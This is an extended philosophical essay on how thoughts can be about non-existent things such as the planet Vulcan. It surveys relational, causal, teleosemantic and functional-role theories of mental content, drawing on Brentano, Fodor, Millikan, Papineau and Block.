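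Crane thinks that contents can't replace objects altogether. If one person thinks of Napoleon's exile on Elba and another thinks of his exile on St Helena, the contents differ, but both people are thinking of Napoleon. Likewise, an astronomer who wondered about Vulcan's mass and one who wondered about the length of its year were both thinking of Vulcan. Crane therefore keeps the idea of an intentional object, which is whatever a thought is about, but denies that intentional objects are a kind of thing. He points out that people speak of an "object of attention" but never of a "thing of attention". To call Vulcan the object of Le Verrier's thought is to say what he was thinking of, whether or not there is any such thing. Crane admits that this account would be circular if there were nothing more to say about thought, and that he has hardly begun to say more.

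Crane concludes that causation cannot be what makes representation possible in general, which looks bad for many physicalists. He argues that representing is not a relation, since people can represent what does not exist, whereas causation is a relation. Some causal theorists reply that a thought is about Vulcan if Vulcan *would* cause it in a world where Vulcan existed. Crane objects that this explains a thought about a non-existent thing by a causal relation that doesn't exist either, and he seems right. But his argument only counts against theories that explain a thought's content by a causal relation between the thought and its own object. Causal relations between the thought and other things might still give it its content.

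### Thinking as a way the thinker is

Kriegel goes further than Crane in interpreting Brentano's 1911 doubt about whether thinking is a relation. He reads Brentano as coming to hold that intentionality is an intrinsic property of the thinker, one the thinker has without being related to anything else. On this view, "Le Verrier was thinking of Vulcan" means that he was a Vulcan-thinker, and that fact does not involve a planet. People mention the planet to describe what sort of thinker he was. Similarly, someone describes a hallucination by the colours and shapes she would be seeing if it were real.

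The argument Kriegel finds in Brentano begins with ordinary comparisons. "Vulcan is smaller than Jupiter" can't be strictly true, because Vulcan doesn't exist. At best it is short for "If Vulcan existed, it would be smaller than Jupiter". If thinking were a relation, "Le Verrier was thinking of Vulcan" would have to be short for "If Vulcan existed, Le Verrier would have been thinking of it". But he really was thinking of it, so thinking is not a relation. Marchesi would reject this argument because it assumes that the terms of a relation must all exist. In a 1915 dictation, Brentano himself tried out the idea of a relation in which only one term needs to exist. Kriegel thinks this idea is barely intelligible, and notes that Brentano didn't publish it.

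Brentano did not face the puzzle in 1874. Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, explains that Brentano then thought science studies only appearances, which are signs of a reality that nobody can fully know. On this view, the object of a thought was an appearance that existed in the act of thinking. Neptune and Vulcan were therefore equally available as objects, and Brentano had no need to distinguish thoughts about what exists from thoughts about what doesn't. The puzzle arises only for people who believe in a world independent of the mind and think that their thoughts concern it. Few astronomers could have accepted Brentano's early view, since they searched for Vulcan with telescopes and so assumed that it would be outside Le Verrier's mind.

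Critics of the non-relational view say that it cannot account for the structure of thoughts. On this view, someone who imagines a small planet near a large star is thinking "smally", "largely", "planetly" and "starly". Someone who imagines a large planet near a small star is thinking in the same four ways, but is imagining something different. Kriegel suggests that a thought can have parts that can be distinguished but not separated, like the two halves of a particle that nobody could split. He admits that this is speculative. Bourget and Mendelovici's defender of the view replies that everyone, including those who believe in propositions, has to explain how the parts of a thought combine. This seems right, so structure is a poor reason for preferring one of these views to another.

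The view also has to explain how thoughts connect with the world. If thinking of Neptune was just a way that Le Verrier was, something else must have made his thought true of Neptune. The same character in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue accepts this and separates two jobs that a content might do, being what a person reasons with and setting the conditions under which the thought is true. The second needs a further explanation. In Le Verrier's case it could be fairly simple, since a planet that fitted his description was about where he said. That fit is a relation, and it depended on Neptune. But he had the thought before anyone knew whether the planet was there, and he would have had the same thought if it had not been there.

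For this reason, the claim that thinking of something is always a relation to it seems the weakest of the three. Meinong's followers can keep it only by accepting relations to things that do not exist. If they are right, the argument against physical aboutness needs a separate reason why thinking could not be both such a relation and fixed by the brain.

### Whether an immaterial mind would do better

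Suppose that Le Verrier's thinking went on in an immaterial soul. His soul would have had no more contact with Vulcan than his brain had, because Vulcan would still not have existed. The three claims cause the same trouble for a soul as for a brain, since none of them mentions matter. If Tuesday turns out dry, Ava's soul could no more have been in touch with Tuesday's rain beforehand than her brain could. Souls and abstract propositions both lack a location, but that does not bring them closer together.

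This reply is sound but limited. Anyone who thinks that only an immaterial mind could think of Vulcan needs a reason other than Vulcan's non-existence.

A dualist's best answer is that immaterial thought needs no contact with its object, because it is directed by its own nature. On this view, a physical state could be about something only by being related to it, but Le Verrier's thought was about Vulcan because of the kind of thought it was. The idea has respectable precedents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of aboutness into "causal" and "formal" ones. Formal theories go back to Aristotle, who thought that when the eye sees something blue, it takes on the blueness without the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brentano's student Edmund Husserl tried to show that a mental act is directed at something whether or not its target exists. The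 dualist can adopt this non-relational view and add that only immaterial things have this kind of directedness.

But the addition needs support, and the non-relational view doesn't provide any. On Kriegel's reading, Brentano holds that being a Vulcan-thinker is a property of the thinker, but the thinker could still be an animal with a brain. McGinn, whose theory is very different, says that reference to non-existent things is "in the head" and fixed by states of the brain. A physicalist could likewise say that a certain state of Le Verrier's brain was, by its nature, a thought of Vulcan.

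The dualist will object that nobody could find Vulcan in that brain state, however carefully they described its cells and their firing. This is reasonable, but saying that a soul has no mass or location doesn't explain why its states are about planets either. The dualist simply takes their directedness as a basic fact. A physicalist can't do that so easily, because a basic fact about what a brain state is directed at looks like an addition to the physical facts. So the physicalist needs an explanation that the dualist does not, though this isn't evidence that souls exist or that brains can't think of Vulcan.

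The physicalist can also say that a thought about Vulcan isn't a relation to Vulcan but depends on relations to things that exist, such as Mercury, the Sun, the planets astronomers had already seen and the words they used. This doesn't require a state to be directed by its intrinsic nature. Bourget and Mendelovici's defender of abstract contents allows something similar, saying that causes, natural functions or a likeness of structure might give a state its content. If so, the first premise of the argument against physical aboutness is false, and a computer's states might stand in such relations too. It is hard to say which relations matter, and why they made Le Verrier's thoughts about a nonexistent planet rather than about the Sun's gravity.

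## Theories that build aboutness from information and selected function

A barometer's reading often drops before a storm because falling air pressure causes both the drop and the storm. The drop doesn't cause the storm, since pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't bring rain, and the storm can't cause the drop, since the storm comes later.

Suppose that a storm comes on 200 evenings out of 1,000, and that a barometer reads "low" on 100 afternoons, 80 of which are followed by a storm. A low reading then raises the chance of a storm that evening from 0.2 to 0.8. On Scarantino's graded measure, it supplies log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits in favour of a storm, several hours before any storm. On Dretske's strict definition, it does not carry the information that a storm is coming, because that definition requires certainty, not because the storm is in the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's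 *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that Dretske did not require a signal to be an effect of what it indicates, and allowed the two to have a common cause. If a law of nature guaranteed a storm after every low reading, the reading would carry information about the future even on his definition.

On the remaining 20 afternoons the barometer reads "low" and no storm comes. The reading raised the chance of a storm on those days too, so a physical state can carry this sort of information about a storm that never happens. This is possible because the probabilities concern kinds of event, and many storms occur on other days. Unicorns, however, never occur. If the chance of meeting one is zero both before and after a reading, the measure divides zero by zero, and the reading supplies no information about them.

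A low barometer reading makes low air pressure practically certain but a storm only probable. If a forecaster's thought were about whatever the reading made most probable, it would be about air pressure. So something other than the strength of the connection must explain why the thought is about the storm.

### A horse taken for a cow

Suppose Ava walks past a field on a dark night, sees a horse and thinks it is a cow. Her brain is in the same state as when she sees cows by day. On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Cows cause this one, but so do horses on dark nights. The state is therefore about cows-or-horses-in-the-dark, and since the animal is a horse in the dark, Ava has made no mistake. Anything else that caused the state would also be part of what it is about, so she could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

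Appealing to information makes the problem worse. If cows cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of the state and horses in the dark cause the other five, then when the state occurs, the probability that a cow is there is 0.95, and the probability that either a cow or a horse in the dark is there is 1. Dretske's strict definition of information requires a probability of 1, so the state carries only the information that one or the other is there, which makes Ava right.

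A thought can have causes it isn't about even when the thinker has made no mistake. If a friend asks Ava where milk comes from, she may think of a cow when there is none nearby. The question caused her thought, but the thought is about a cow. When she does see a cow, the pattern of light on her retina is as much a cause of her state as the cow is, yet she is thinking about the cow. Tallis raised the same difficulty about the cup.

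One early proposal was to count only what causes the state in normal conditions, such as good light. This excludes the horse, but not the friend's question or the pattern on the retina. Dretske suggested a learning period, in which a teacher shows the learner plenty of cows until the state acquires the function of responding to them. After that, any other cause produces an error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if a horse had wandered past in the dark on the last day of lessons, it would have caused the state too, so we could just as well say that the learner had learned to respond to cows-or-horses-in-the-dark. Replying that the teacher meant cows relies on what the teacher was thinking about, which is the kind of thing the theory has to explain.

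### Fodor's laws

Fodor's own proposal, first published in 1987, was that some causes of a state depend on others. A horse in the dark causes Ava's state only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses in the dark would stop too. But if Ava bought a torch, and horses stopped causing it, cows would go on doing so. The dependence runs in one direction, so Fodor called it asymmetric. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory, a state is about cows if it meets three conditions:

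- It is a law that cows cause the state.
- If anything else causes the state, its doing so depends on cows' doing so, and not the other way round.
- This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their saliva is not about food.

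The theory gives the right result for the horse and for the friend's question. One objection is that a surgeon with an electrode could presumably produce the same brain state whether or not cows had any effect on Ava. If so, at least one cause of the state does not depend on cows, and the second condition fails. Since an electrode could produce almost any brain state, the conditions might hardly ever be met.

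A more serious objection is that the dependence itself is hard to explain. The brain state is an electrical and chemical event, and there is no obvious physical reason why horses should be able to cause it only because cows can. The natural explanation is that the state means "cow" and Ava mistakes the horse for a cow. But Fodor can't use this explanation, because he wanted the dependence to explain the meaning. Unless there is another explanation, his theory seems to describe a consequence of aboutness rather than its source.

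Fodor's appeal to laws offers him a way to explain thoughts about unicorns. A law can hold even if nothing meets its conditions. Newton's first law describes how a body moves when no force acts on it, though there may never have been such a body. Similarly, it could be a law that unicorns cause a certain brain state, even though none exist. Fodor can then say that the state is about unicorns because a law links it to the property of being a unicorn. This avoids Crane's objection to explaining a thought by what its object would have caused, because a law, if it holds, is part of the actual world.

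It is unclear whether such a law has the right place in the order of dependence. Pictures and stories cause all the thoughts about unicorns that people actually have. A real unicorn would presumably cause such a thought because it looked like the pictures, which suggests that its effect would depend on the effect of the pictures. Fodor could reply that this is only how people learned about unicorns, and that the third condition sets such history aside. That may be right, but we can observe what happens with cows when the light improves, and we have no similar test for unicorns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the proposal does not work for Vulcan, because laws connect properties and Vulcan was supposed to be an individual planet.

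Impossible objects are harder still, because a round square could not stand in front of someone and cause a thought. In the usual logic of counterfactuals, which are sentences about what would happen if something were the case, any sentence with an impossible "if" clause is true. So it is true that a round square would cause thoughts of round squares, and also true that it would cause thoughts of cows. A law about round squares would therefore not distinguish one thought from the other. Some logicians treat impossible suppositions differently, but they would still have to say what physical fact makes one of these sentences true and the other false.

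The obvious solution is that the thought of a round square is made from the thoughts of being round and being square, and there are plenty of round things and square things. This seems right, and Fodor believed that thoughts have parts that combine this way. But once he explains round squares like this, he hardly needs a law about unicorns, because the thought of a unicorn could be made from thoughts of horses and horns.

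### Purposes that go unfulfilled

A fuel gauge gets its function from its makers, but natural selection can also give things functions, though nobody intends them. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, and the noise made no difference, so the pumping, not the noise, helps explain why there are hearts today. In the sense that matters here, a thing's function is whatever effect led selection to favour things of its type, so the function of a heart is to pump. A heart too diseased to pump still has this function. A thing can also have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, though nearly all of them die without doing so.

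Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a theory of content based on functions of this kind in 1984. In *Naturalizing intentionality*, Millikan (2000) also uses these functions to argue, against Brentano, that things other than minds can be directed at what does not exist. The purpose of a stomach is to digest food, and the purpose of a protective blink is to keep sand out of the eye. Either purpose can go unfulfilled, because food may not arrive or the sand may get in. A stomach that receives no food still has a purpose that corresponds to a digested meal, even though there is no such meal. But a stomach is not mental, and its purpose does not come from anyone's mind.

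Millikan rejects the objection that stomachs have purposes only by analogy with things people design. She argues that the objection is circular, because its only basis for denying that natural purposes are real purposes is that they are not mental. She also doubts that the analogy would explain much. If stomachs had pretend intentionality, one would expect them to have pretend aboutness too, but a stomach is not about anything, even in a pretend way.

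In Millikan's example, an empty stomach has no contact with the missing meal, but it still has the purpose of digesting food because earlier stomachs digested meals. The argument against physical aboutness requires that a physical state about a thing be related to *that* thing. Millikan's example suggests that a state could instead be connected to an absent thing through its relations to earlier things of the same kind. But the example does not show that the stomach, or any other physical thing, is about anything. To show that, Millikan needs to explain how a purpose can give a state content.

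### Producers and consumers

Dretske, who came to think that information alone was not enough, proposed in 1986 that a state is about what it has the function of indicating. He tested the idea on ocean bacteria that cannot live where there is much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. Dretske saw that the magnets' function could be to indicate the direction of safety, but could just as well be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because evolution had favoured bacteria whose magnets indicated the direction of safety by indicating the direction of the field. The magnets misrepresent something near the bar magnet only if their function is to indicate the direction of safety.

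Millikan and Papineau avoid this problem by starting from what happens after the state occurs. *Teleosemantics* illustrates their approach with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Vervets run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. Looking up protects a monkey from eagles but not from snakes, so according to Papineau the eagle call is about an eagle, whatever caused the producer to make it.

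In general, a consumer responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*, and has the function of achieving an end *E*. *R* then represents the condition *C* under which *B* will bring about *E*. With the eagle call, *B* is looking up, *E* is not getting caught, and *C* is an eagle's being nearby. The producer and the consumer can also be two parts of one animal. If a monkey's visual system produces a certain brain state and its muscles respond to that state as they do to the eagle call, the brain state is about eagles too. Likewise, the machinery that makes the bacteria swim keeps them alive only if their internal magnet points towards water with less oxygen, so the magnet's direction represents where that water is. A bar magnet can make this representation wrong.

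The eagle call shows how a state can be false, even most of the time. Suppose that out of 100 eagle calls, 95 are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. A false alarm only makes the monkeys glance at the sky, but one of the other five calls may save a life. Looking up at a cloud doesn't help a monkey, so selection favoured the call because of the cases where an eagle was there. The call is therefore about eagles, even though most calls are false alarms. On a theory that identifies a state's content with its most probable cause, the call would be about clouds and aeroplanes.

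This approach can also explain how a state can be about the future. Suppose a bird eats more than usual when the air pressure falls. The extra food is useful if a storm then stops the bird from feeding, and otherwise it is just extra weight. Selection favoured this response because storms followed often enough. Here *R* is the brain state that the falling pressure causes, *B* is eating, *E* is surviving a long time without food, and *C* is that a storm is on its way. So the bird's state is about a storm that has not happened, and the state is false if the weather clears up instead. The coming storm has no effect on the state, which got its content when earlier storms killed birds that had not eaten enough.

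### States that describe and states that direct

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. A belief is at fault if it doesn't fit the world, but a desire can go unsatisfied without misrepresenting anything. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, give the example of a woman who wants a martini that confers eternal life. No such drink exists, so her desire is never satisfied.

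Millikan thinks all intentionality involves one direction of fit or the other. Some states describe how things are, and others direct behaviour towards how things are to be. A directing state is about the result it has the function of guiding some mechanism to produce. When someone plans to paint a white door green, the plan's function is to guide her hands until the door is green. The plan is about a green door even if she runs out of paint and the door stays white. Directing states are normally about what is not yet so. This causes no difficulty because their function is to change things.

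A stomach has a purpose, but it isn't about digested food. Millikan argues that a purpose involves aboutness only if a state represents it, and that a state can represent a purpose only if it belongs to a set of states that could have represented other purposes. For example, a slightly different plan for a door could have been a plan for a blue door. Possible plans correspond systematically to possible results, as points on a map correspond to places. A stomach is different because nothing in it could have given it another purpose.

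Describing states form systematic sets too, but Millikan explains their content differently. It depends on *how* they help their consumers succeed, not on what they have the function of bringing about. A honey bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and length of the dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The other bees then fly out and feed. Explaining why this worked in the past requires mentioning that there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the dance, so the dance represents that there is nectar at that place. Bees can apparently use the dance without understanding it. Millikan notes that the dancer returns to the nectar by the roundabout route it first took, whereas the bees that watched the dance take a direct one.

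The literature on teleosemantics has focused mostly on describing states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. This focus may have made absent objects look more puzzling than they are, because people more naturally ask what a false belief could be related to than what an unfinished job could be related to. But directing states do not explain every case of an absent object. Ava's expectation of rain on Tuesday describes Tuesday, and she cannot make it rain. To explain her expectation, a teleosemantic theory needs something like the account of the bird.

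Millikan says that the theory covers not only thoughts but also bee dances, the thumps rabbits use to warn of danger, and conventional charts and diagrams. Morgan and Piccinini argue that theories built on information and function count too many things as representations unless they also say what role a representation plays in the system that contains it. Even with that requirement, they find representations in plants, and they conclude that more work is needed to identify a distinctively mental kind. This seems right, so teleosemantics does not by itself explain what is special about human thought. But their conclusion gives little support to someone who thinks that no physical state could be about an absent thing, since it implies that the states of plants may be.

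### The frog

A frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past, and gets a meal if the thing is a fly. Fodor, who had devised a teleological theory and soon abandoned it, used the frog to argue that functions cannot determine content. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things around a pond are flies, we can describe the function of the frog's visual system either as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake only on the first description.

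Defenders replied that selection is a causal process, and that it can depend on just one of two properties that always go together. Hearts that pump also thump, but only the pumping helped animals to survive. Likewise, frogs benefited from catching flies, not from catching specks of dirt. Papineau thinks this shows that the frog's state is about flies, but he sees that similar reasoning could make it about stomach-fillers or nutrients. A fly is no use unless it reaches the stomach, and a full stomach is no use unless nutrients reach the blood. He answers that each part of an animal has its own job. The system that aims the tongue has done its job once it has caught the fly, and if the frog then can't swallow, a different part has failed. This distinction changed Papineau's mind, because he had earlier thought that there was no definite answer about the frog.

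Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, holds instead that a perceptual state is about what the visual system has the function of responding to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. They respond to small, dark, moving things, so the frog's state is about those. Her view fits the way scientists explain vision, and it avoids an objection to Millikan and Papineau. Critics say their view implies that the frog's state should be about uninfected flies, since eating an infected one may kill the frog.

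The choice between these views matters more for the bird than for the frog. If a state is about what the system has the function of responding to, then the bird's state is about low pressure, and no state of this kind could be about the future. Millikan has objected that tomorrow never causes anyone's thought about tomorrow. Neander can answer that she is explaining only perception, but she then needs another explanation for thoughts about tomorrow. On Papineau's view, the bird's state is about a storm. His view seems to explain thoughts about absent things better, even if Neander is right about frogs.

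Papineau's view has some strange consequences. Paul Pietroski imagined simple creatures called kimu, whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu able to detect red and eager to approach it, so they climb hills to look at the sunrise and escape the snorf. On Papineau's view, the state that sends them uphill is about the absence of snorf, because approaching red things helps them only when it takes them away from snorf. This seems strange because a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and the state seems to be about something red. Papineau accepts the consequence for a creature that does nothing else with the state. But if kimu also used it to find apples and avoid blood, redness would be the condition that made all these activities succeed, and he thinks the state might then be about red. Since people use what they see for many purposes, the contents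 of their perceptions may be much more definite than a frog's.

Some distinctions in thought may be too fine for any history of selection to explain. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, but a person can think of one fact without the other. Hutto and Myin claim that teleosemantics explains only a poorer relation between states and the world, not real mental content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this charge depends on two separate demands, that content can be true and that it is intensional, and succeeds only if teleosemantics has to meet both. The distinction is useful because a bee's dance can be false even if nothing about it separates three-sided things from three-angled ones.

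### Concepts with no instances, and thoughts with no precedent

Unicorns have never existed, so they have never helped to explain why anything succeeded. A theory based on past success therefore seems unable to say how a state could be about them. One reply is that the theory is right to give the word "unicorn" no referent, because it has none. But that reply doesn't distinguish thoughts about unicorns from thoughts about phlogiston, which are plainly different. The more promising reply is that teleosemantics applies directly only to simple concepts, and that people build the rest from these.

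That reply assumes that no simple concept is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Georges Rey has questioned this assumption. The redness that a tomato appears to have may be a counterexample. If this redness is simple and nothing really has it, it never helped to explain why anyone succeeded. A defender could say that experiences of red are about how surfaces reflect light, and that people are wrong about what this property is like. This view of colour is reasonable but not obvious, so the defender would have to argue for it separately.

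Other contents do have instances but are too new for selection to have favoured them. A bee may dance for a spot that no bee has danced for before. Papineau, following Millikan, uses a chameleon to explain this. Selection favoured the mechanism that matches the animal's skin to its background, so if a chameleon sits on a branch of an unusual brown, its skin has the function of matching that brown, even if no chameleon has been that colour before. Likewise, the new dance gets its function from the whole system of dancing. Papineau applies this to "old tables make good toothpicks", a sentence he thinks nobody had thought of before he wrote it, though its parts and the system that combines them are familiar.

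The bee's dance also helps explain, in a limited way, how a representation can be about something merely possible. A dance can indicate any place within the system's range, including a bare rock where nothing has ever grown. A bee that danced for the rock would wrongly represent nectar there. The dance can represent nectar that doesn't exist because its content comes from a rule, and that rule was selected because earlier dances led bees to real flowers.

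Papineau holds that learning can be a kind of selection, which would explain how the concept of a table has a function even though no genes spread because they gave people that concept. A learner tries out different responses and keeps the ones that work, and a response then has the function of producing the effect for which the learner kept it. Selection may also happen through culture over longer periods, when children take over useful ways of thinking from their parents. Whether the training of a neural network counts as selection in this sense is a further question. The account is plausible for the concept of a table, but much less clear for the concepts of a quark or democracy. Quarks are everywhere, so it is hard to see how anyone could have kept a response because it worked where there were quarks and failed where there weren't.

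Papineau's account of desire has trouble explaining a wish for rain tomorrow. On that account, a desire is about the effect it has the function of producing, but wishing has never produced rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would have to say that such desires get their contents from the concepts in them, and that these concepts get their contents from other beliefs and desires, which do affect what happens. It is then difficult to say which desires get their contents directly and which indirectly without just picking whatever answer saves the theory.

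### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact copy of him from the material there. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his parts has a function in the sense that Millikan and Papineau use. According to teleosemantics, nothing in his head is about anything. Most people find this hard to believe, since he can see a chair, walk round it and sit down.

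Some of the thoughts people are inclined to attribute to Swampman would be odd in any case. He can't remember his childhood, because he didn't have one, and he may seem to remember leaving his wife at home although he has no wife. But these examples show only that many of his thoughts would be false, and false thoughts still have content. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts with another coincidence. He imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a copy of his old car, with a "fuel gauge" that doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Dretske thought it would be wrong to call the gauge broken, as people may want to, because nobody designed it to do anything. This is convincing about the gauge, but it doesn't settle much about Swampman, whose eyes and legs work together well.

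The main reply is that teleosemantics is a theory about what representation really is, not about what people mean by the word. Before anyone knew chemistry, people would have called any clear, drinkable liquid "water", but they would have been wrong if it was not H₂O. Millikan and Neander use this comparison to argue that even if Swampman existed, he would only seem to have thoughts. Papineau, in his 2016 chapter, more cautiously admits that if Swampman existed, teleosemantics would be false, because representation would not then require a history. But there is no Swampman, and everything that actually represents has a history of selection. Papineau thinks this is no accident, because he finds it incredible that anything so complicated and useful could arise by chance.

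Papineau's version is easier to accept, but it makes the history look less important. A rival view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, keeps most of the theory but leaves the history out. On this view, a belief is true when the actions it leads to would satisfy the person's desires, and Swampman can have beliefs as soon as he starts acting. Papineau replies that dropping the history would gain us nothing, just like allowing that a watch might not be the work of a watchmaker. But dropping it would help where there is real disagreement over whether a thing has the right sort of history, as there is with computers. The rival view is hard to dismiss until it is clear why the past should matter to what a state is about now.

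Consciousness makes Swampman a harder case for these theories. Many philosophers believe that whether someone is conscious at a given moment depends only on what is going on inside her then. If so, Swampman is conscious from the start, and he has an experience of red when he faces a ripe tomato. It presumably seems to him that something in front of him is red, and that state appears to be about something. Dretske avoided this result by denying that Swampman would be conscious, because he thought consciousness depends on what states represent. Anyone who thinks Swampman would see the tomato as red has to accept that at least some aboutness does not need a history.

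## The functionalist reply from roles, combination and planning

According to functionalism, a state is a belief or a fear because of its causal role, just as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is a rubber wedge or a brick. A state's causal role consists of what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. Ava's expectation of rain counts as a belief partly because seeing clouds caused it, and partly because it combines with her wish to stay dry and makes her fetch an umbrella. A computer state with the same role would be a belief too. Since a state's role depends on what it does or would do, not on its distant origins, a functionalist can also accept that Swampman has beliefs from the start.

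Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, separates two claims a functionalist might make. The first is that a state has any content at all only because it plays a suitable role in a thinker's psychology. The second is that the role also determines which content the state has, so that a belief about rain differs from a belief about a late bus because the two lead to different conclusions and actions. Theories that make the second claim are functional-role theories. They explain what a thought means by how it is used in thinking, and *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes them as denying that thoughts have content prior to that use.

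The role that fixes a thought's content includes only the causes and effects that matter to reasoning, deciding and the like. A cheerful thought might strengthen somebody's immune system, but that effect has nothing to do with what the thought is about. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares thoughts with herring, whose culinary role includes whatever affects human dining but not the amusement they may give to penguins.

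Functional-role theories suit logical words such as "if", which have a clear role in thought but don't stand for anything in the world that a thinker could detect. Suppose a thinker has stored "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". When she learns that Felix is a cat, she tends to conclude that he is an animal, and when she learns that he is not an animal, she tends to conclude that he is not a cat. If someone asks whether he is an animal, she tends to check whether he is a cat. On a functional-role theory, a state that works like this means "if".

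The same approach can distinguish between thoughts about different things that do not exist. Physics students learn "force" and "mass" by using the terms together to solve problems, not from separate definitions. Block, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, applies this to phlogiston. Modern scientists can understand the phlogiston theory only by learning roughly how eighteenth-century chemists reasoned with its terms. Those chemists had no phlogiston to detect, but the term had a definite role in their reasoning, very different from the role of "Vulcan" in astronomy.

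### Roles inside the head and roles that reach outside it

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth reason in the same way with the word "water", but she is thinking about H₂O and her double about XYZ. So what goes on in the head does not fully determine what a thought is about.

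Block answers by dividing meaning into two factors. The first is the thought's role inside the thinker, which extends roughly as far as the skin. The second is the thought's connection to things outside, which a causal theory might explain. The shared inner role explains why both women would run to the nearest pool if their clothes caught fire, and the outer factor explains why only one of them is thinking about H₂O.

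Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher, uses a single factor, a role that includes a concept's connections to the world. On his view, part of what makes something the concept of red is that it is involved in seeing red objects, and part of what makes something the concept of danger is how it affects action. Block doubts that this really differs from the two-factor version. If an astronaut lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home that there is water all round him, he is wrong, although XYZ is now what he sees and touches. Harman therefore has to say that the role concerns what the astronaut *normally* refers to. Block thinks that with enough such additions, Harman has the outer factor again under another name.

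Vulcan doesn't exist, so the outer factor supplies no planet and only the inner role is left. Jerry Fodor accused Block of assuming that if you take away a thought's relation to the world, what remains is still meaning. Block replied that he didn't need to call the inner role a kind of meaning, since it could be just one of the things that determine meaning. This is a fair defence of his theory, but it means that the inner role of "Vulcan" may not be enough to make a thought be about Vulcan. The functionalist does better to point out that the thought has parts about planets, orbits and the Sun, which all exist.

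### Building a thought from its parts

Suppose a system has one state for horses and another for winged things. If it can apply both to a single animal, it can form a state for winged horses. The system would infer from this new state that the animal has hooves and wings, and would apply the state to any winged horse it met. The new state has this role because of the roles of its parts and the way the system joins them. A system that merely had both states at once could not distinguish a winged horse from a horse with a pigeon on its back.

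A description that nothing could satisfy works in the same way. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. A program that can test whether a number is prime, and can pick the largest number from a collection, can find that the largest prime below 100 is 97. Without the limit, combining the two abilities gives the description "the largest prime", which fits nothing. Multiplying any list of primes together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are all missing from the list. Since there is no largest prime, it can't have caused anything or helped anyone to succeed, but both parts of the description apply to ordinary numbers. A program could even reason with the whole description by assuming that such a number exists, deriving a contradiction and concluding that it doesn't.

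This also distinguishes "the largest prime" from "the round square", which were a problem for theories based on laws about what *would* cause a thought. Neither description could be true of anything, but they have different parts and lead to different conclusions. Russell's analysis of "Vulcan" likewise replaced a name with a description made of parts, and the functionalist adds an account of how a physical system could combine them.

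Block argues that human thought must involve something like this, because people can think so many different things. His example is sentences saying that one twelve-digit number times another equals some number about twice as long. By his count, the number of such sentences has more than forty digits, while the number of seconds since the beginning of time has about eighteen. People have only ever thought a tiny fraction of these sentences, but anyone who can do long multiplication can think any of them. It is hard to see how a brain could make so many thoughts possible without building them from a small stock of parts.

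### A robot and three doors

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to a storeroom. One route goes through doors 1 and 2 and takes 50 seconds. Another goes through door 3 and takes 30. The robot records an open door as 1 and a closed door as 0, so the three doors have eight possible arrangements, from 000 to 111. Its sensors detect that only door 1 is open, and it stores 100 in a memory for the current arrangement. It can open door 2 in 10 seconds, but door 3 is stiff and takes 40.

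Before moving, the robot tries out plans by putting other codes into a second memory and calculating how long each plan would take.

| Code | Doors open | Opening | Travelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 and 2 | 10 s | 50 s | 60 s |
| 101 | 1 and 3 | 40 s | 30 s | 70 s |
| 111 | all three | 50 s | 30 s | 80 s |

The robot opens door 2 and sets off. Arrangement 101 never occurs, but the code for it helped determine what the robot did. If door 3 had taken only 20 seconds to open, the total for 101 would have been 50 seconds, and the robot would have gone to door 3 instead.

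The same code does different things in different memories. In the memory for the current arrangement, 101 would send the robot at door 3 as if it were open. In the trial memory, the robot only uses it in a calculation. A third memory could hold a goal, and 101 stored there would make the robot open door 3. A functionalist can treat these as simple versions of believing, supposing and wanting, with the memory fixing the attitude and the code fixing the content. If a draught shuts door 1 and the robot doesn't notice, the code in the first memory is wrong and the robot bumps into the door. The codes in the trial memory are not mistakes, even though none matches the doors.

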